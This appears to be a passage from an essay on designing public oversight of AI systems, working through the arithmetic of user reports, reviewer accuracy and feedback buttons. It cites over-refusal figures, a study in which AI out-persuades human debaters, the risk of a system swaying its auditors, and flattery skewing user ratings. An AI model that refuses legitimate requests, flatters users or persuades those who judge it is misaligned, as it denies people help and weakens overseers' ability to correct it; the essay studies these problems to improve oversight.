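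A second difference is that a wrongly accused model does not lose its livelihood or quit the community in distress. An investigation of a model can therefore start on weaker evidence than an accusation against an artist. False alarms still harm other people. If a developer responds to every complaint by making a model more cautious, the model will refuse more legitimate requests. In Owens and colleagues' study, 19.6% of the posts described refusals or trouble with safety filters, more than the 13.1% that described invented or incorrect law. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, an unnecessary refusal may be a serious loss.

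Designers should worry most about an AI system's ability to argue with the people who judge it. Unlike an artist accused on a livestream, who often faces a hostile audience while trying to draw, a chatbot may be the most persuasive party in the conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasiveness in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

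In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance and could win cash prizes. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinion 8.3 points, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. Over the first two experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. The AI's advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

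Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals could sway the people auditing it. Their experiments don't test this directly, since participants judged policies and charity appeals rather than the AI's own conduct. An auditor who expects to be misled may also be harder to persuade. But most users who click an approval button don't think of themselves as auditors, and they have just spent several minutes talking with the system they are rating.

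### What 530 reports can tell a reviewer

Suppose people hold 100,000 conversations with an AI system and 100 of them are harmful. Users report 30% of the harmful conversations and 0.5% of the rest, which produces 30 correct reports and about 500 mistaken ones. If the company treated every report as correct, it would be wrong about 94% of the time.

The same reports are very useful for deciding which conversations to read first. A conversation has a 0.1% chance of being harmful before anyone reports it, and a report raises that chance almost sixtyfold. If a specialist needs ten minutes per conversation, reading all 530 reported conversations takes about 88 hours and could uncover 30 harmful ones. Finding 30 by reading conversations at random would take about 5,000 hours.

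The number of reports is a poor measure of how much harm a system does.

| Situation | Harmful conversations | Reports | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 530 | 5.7% |
| Harm doubles | 200 | 559 | 10.7% |
| Users report 0.6% of harmless conversations | 100 | 629 | 4.8% |

When harm doubles, the number of reports rises by less than 6%. It rises by 19% if users become a little quicker to report harmless conversations, perhaps after an alarming news story, or if a group files 100 false reports. A newspaper or regulator that compared the totals would think the system with the extra false reports was the worst, although another does twice as much harm.

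The example also assumes that users are more likely to report harmful conversations than harmless ones, but the opposite may be true for flattery. If users clicked thumbs-down on 2% of flattering answers and 5% of candid ones, a thumbs-down would be evidence that the answer was candid. A company that sent its reviewers the answers with the most thumbs-down clicks would then direct them away from the flattering ones.

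### Designing around these errors

The recommendations below are inferences, because none of the evidence so far comes from a trial that compared designs for public oversight.

A company could test its raters on conversations whose right answers it already knows. The Czech experiment with feedback offers some support for this, though its participants were identifying AI text rather than judging behaviour. Planting harmful answers in real conversations would be wrong, so the company would need volunteers who know they are being tested. It would also need many harmless examples, because a rater would have to judge about 600 of them without a false report to show with 95% confidence that they mistakenly report fewer than 0.5% of harmless conversations. Measuring a whole group is more realistic than measuring each user.

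The company also needs a way to establish the correct answer for each test item. Invented court cases and forbidden actions make good test items because the company can check them against a database or a log. If a panel of experts disagrees about whether an AI's response is too flattering, the company should leave that response out or record the disagreement instead of treating one view as correct.

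Companies that publish the number of reports they receive should also publish how many they reviewed and how many they confirmed. YouTube does something similar for copyright claims, with separate figures for each tool. In the example above, confirmed cases would double from 30 to 60 when harm doubled, while total reports barely changed. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's reviewers unless they could examine some of the conversations. After a trial on a public collection of chats, Anthropic has let outside researchers put their own questions to a tool that analyses Claude conversations. The company says it did not steer their questions towards flattering results. Similar access could let outsiders check a company's published error rates.

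Reviewers should not rely only on reports to choose which conversations to read, because they would miss the 70 harmful conversations that nobody reported. A reviewer who has confirmed 30 cases cannot tell whether users caught 30% of the harm or 3%. Reading a random sample of the unreported conversations would help, but the sample has to be large. A sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about seven harmful ones, and finding seven would put the estimate of how many users had missed at roughly 28 to 143. Random sampling is impractical for events as rare as the four break-ins among 481 million transcripts, so the developer has to search the logs for specific signs. Sampling works best for common problems that users don't report, such as flattery.

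Experts should review reports before a company penalises anyone or retrains a model, and one review may not be enough. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of harmful conversations and mistakenly confirm 5% of harmless ones. They would confirm 27 harmful and 25 harmless conversations from the 530 reports, so almost half of the confirmed cases would be wrong. If a second reviewer with the same accuracy checked those 52 independently, about 24 harmful conversations and 1 harmless one would remain. The improvement would be smaller if the two reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

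Reviewers could also work from the transcript and logs without talking to the system, which would give it less opportunity to persuade them. Shorter answers might also reduce this risk, though they wouldn't remove it. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it lost its advantage over coached debaters but still moved opinion by nearly ten points.

Approval buttons need a similar safeguard, although they don't look like penalties. When thumbs-down clicks feed directly into training, each one makes the model less likely to give answers like the one the user disliked, and no expert checks whether the user was right. A company could give these clicks little weight and test each new version for flattery before release, using measures that don't depend on whether users enjoyed the answers.

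Temporary measures can start on weaker evidence than permanent ones. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return ChatGPT users to the previous version of GPT-4o, and it could have restored the new version if the complaints had been wrong.
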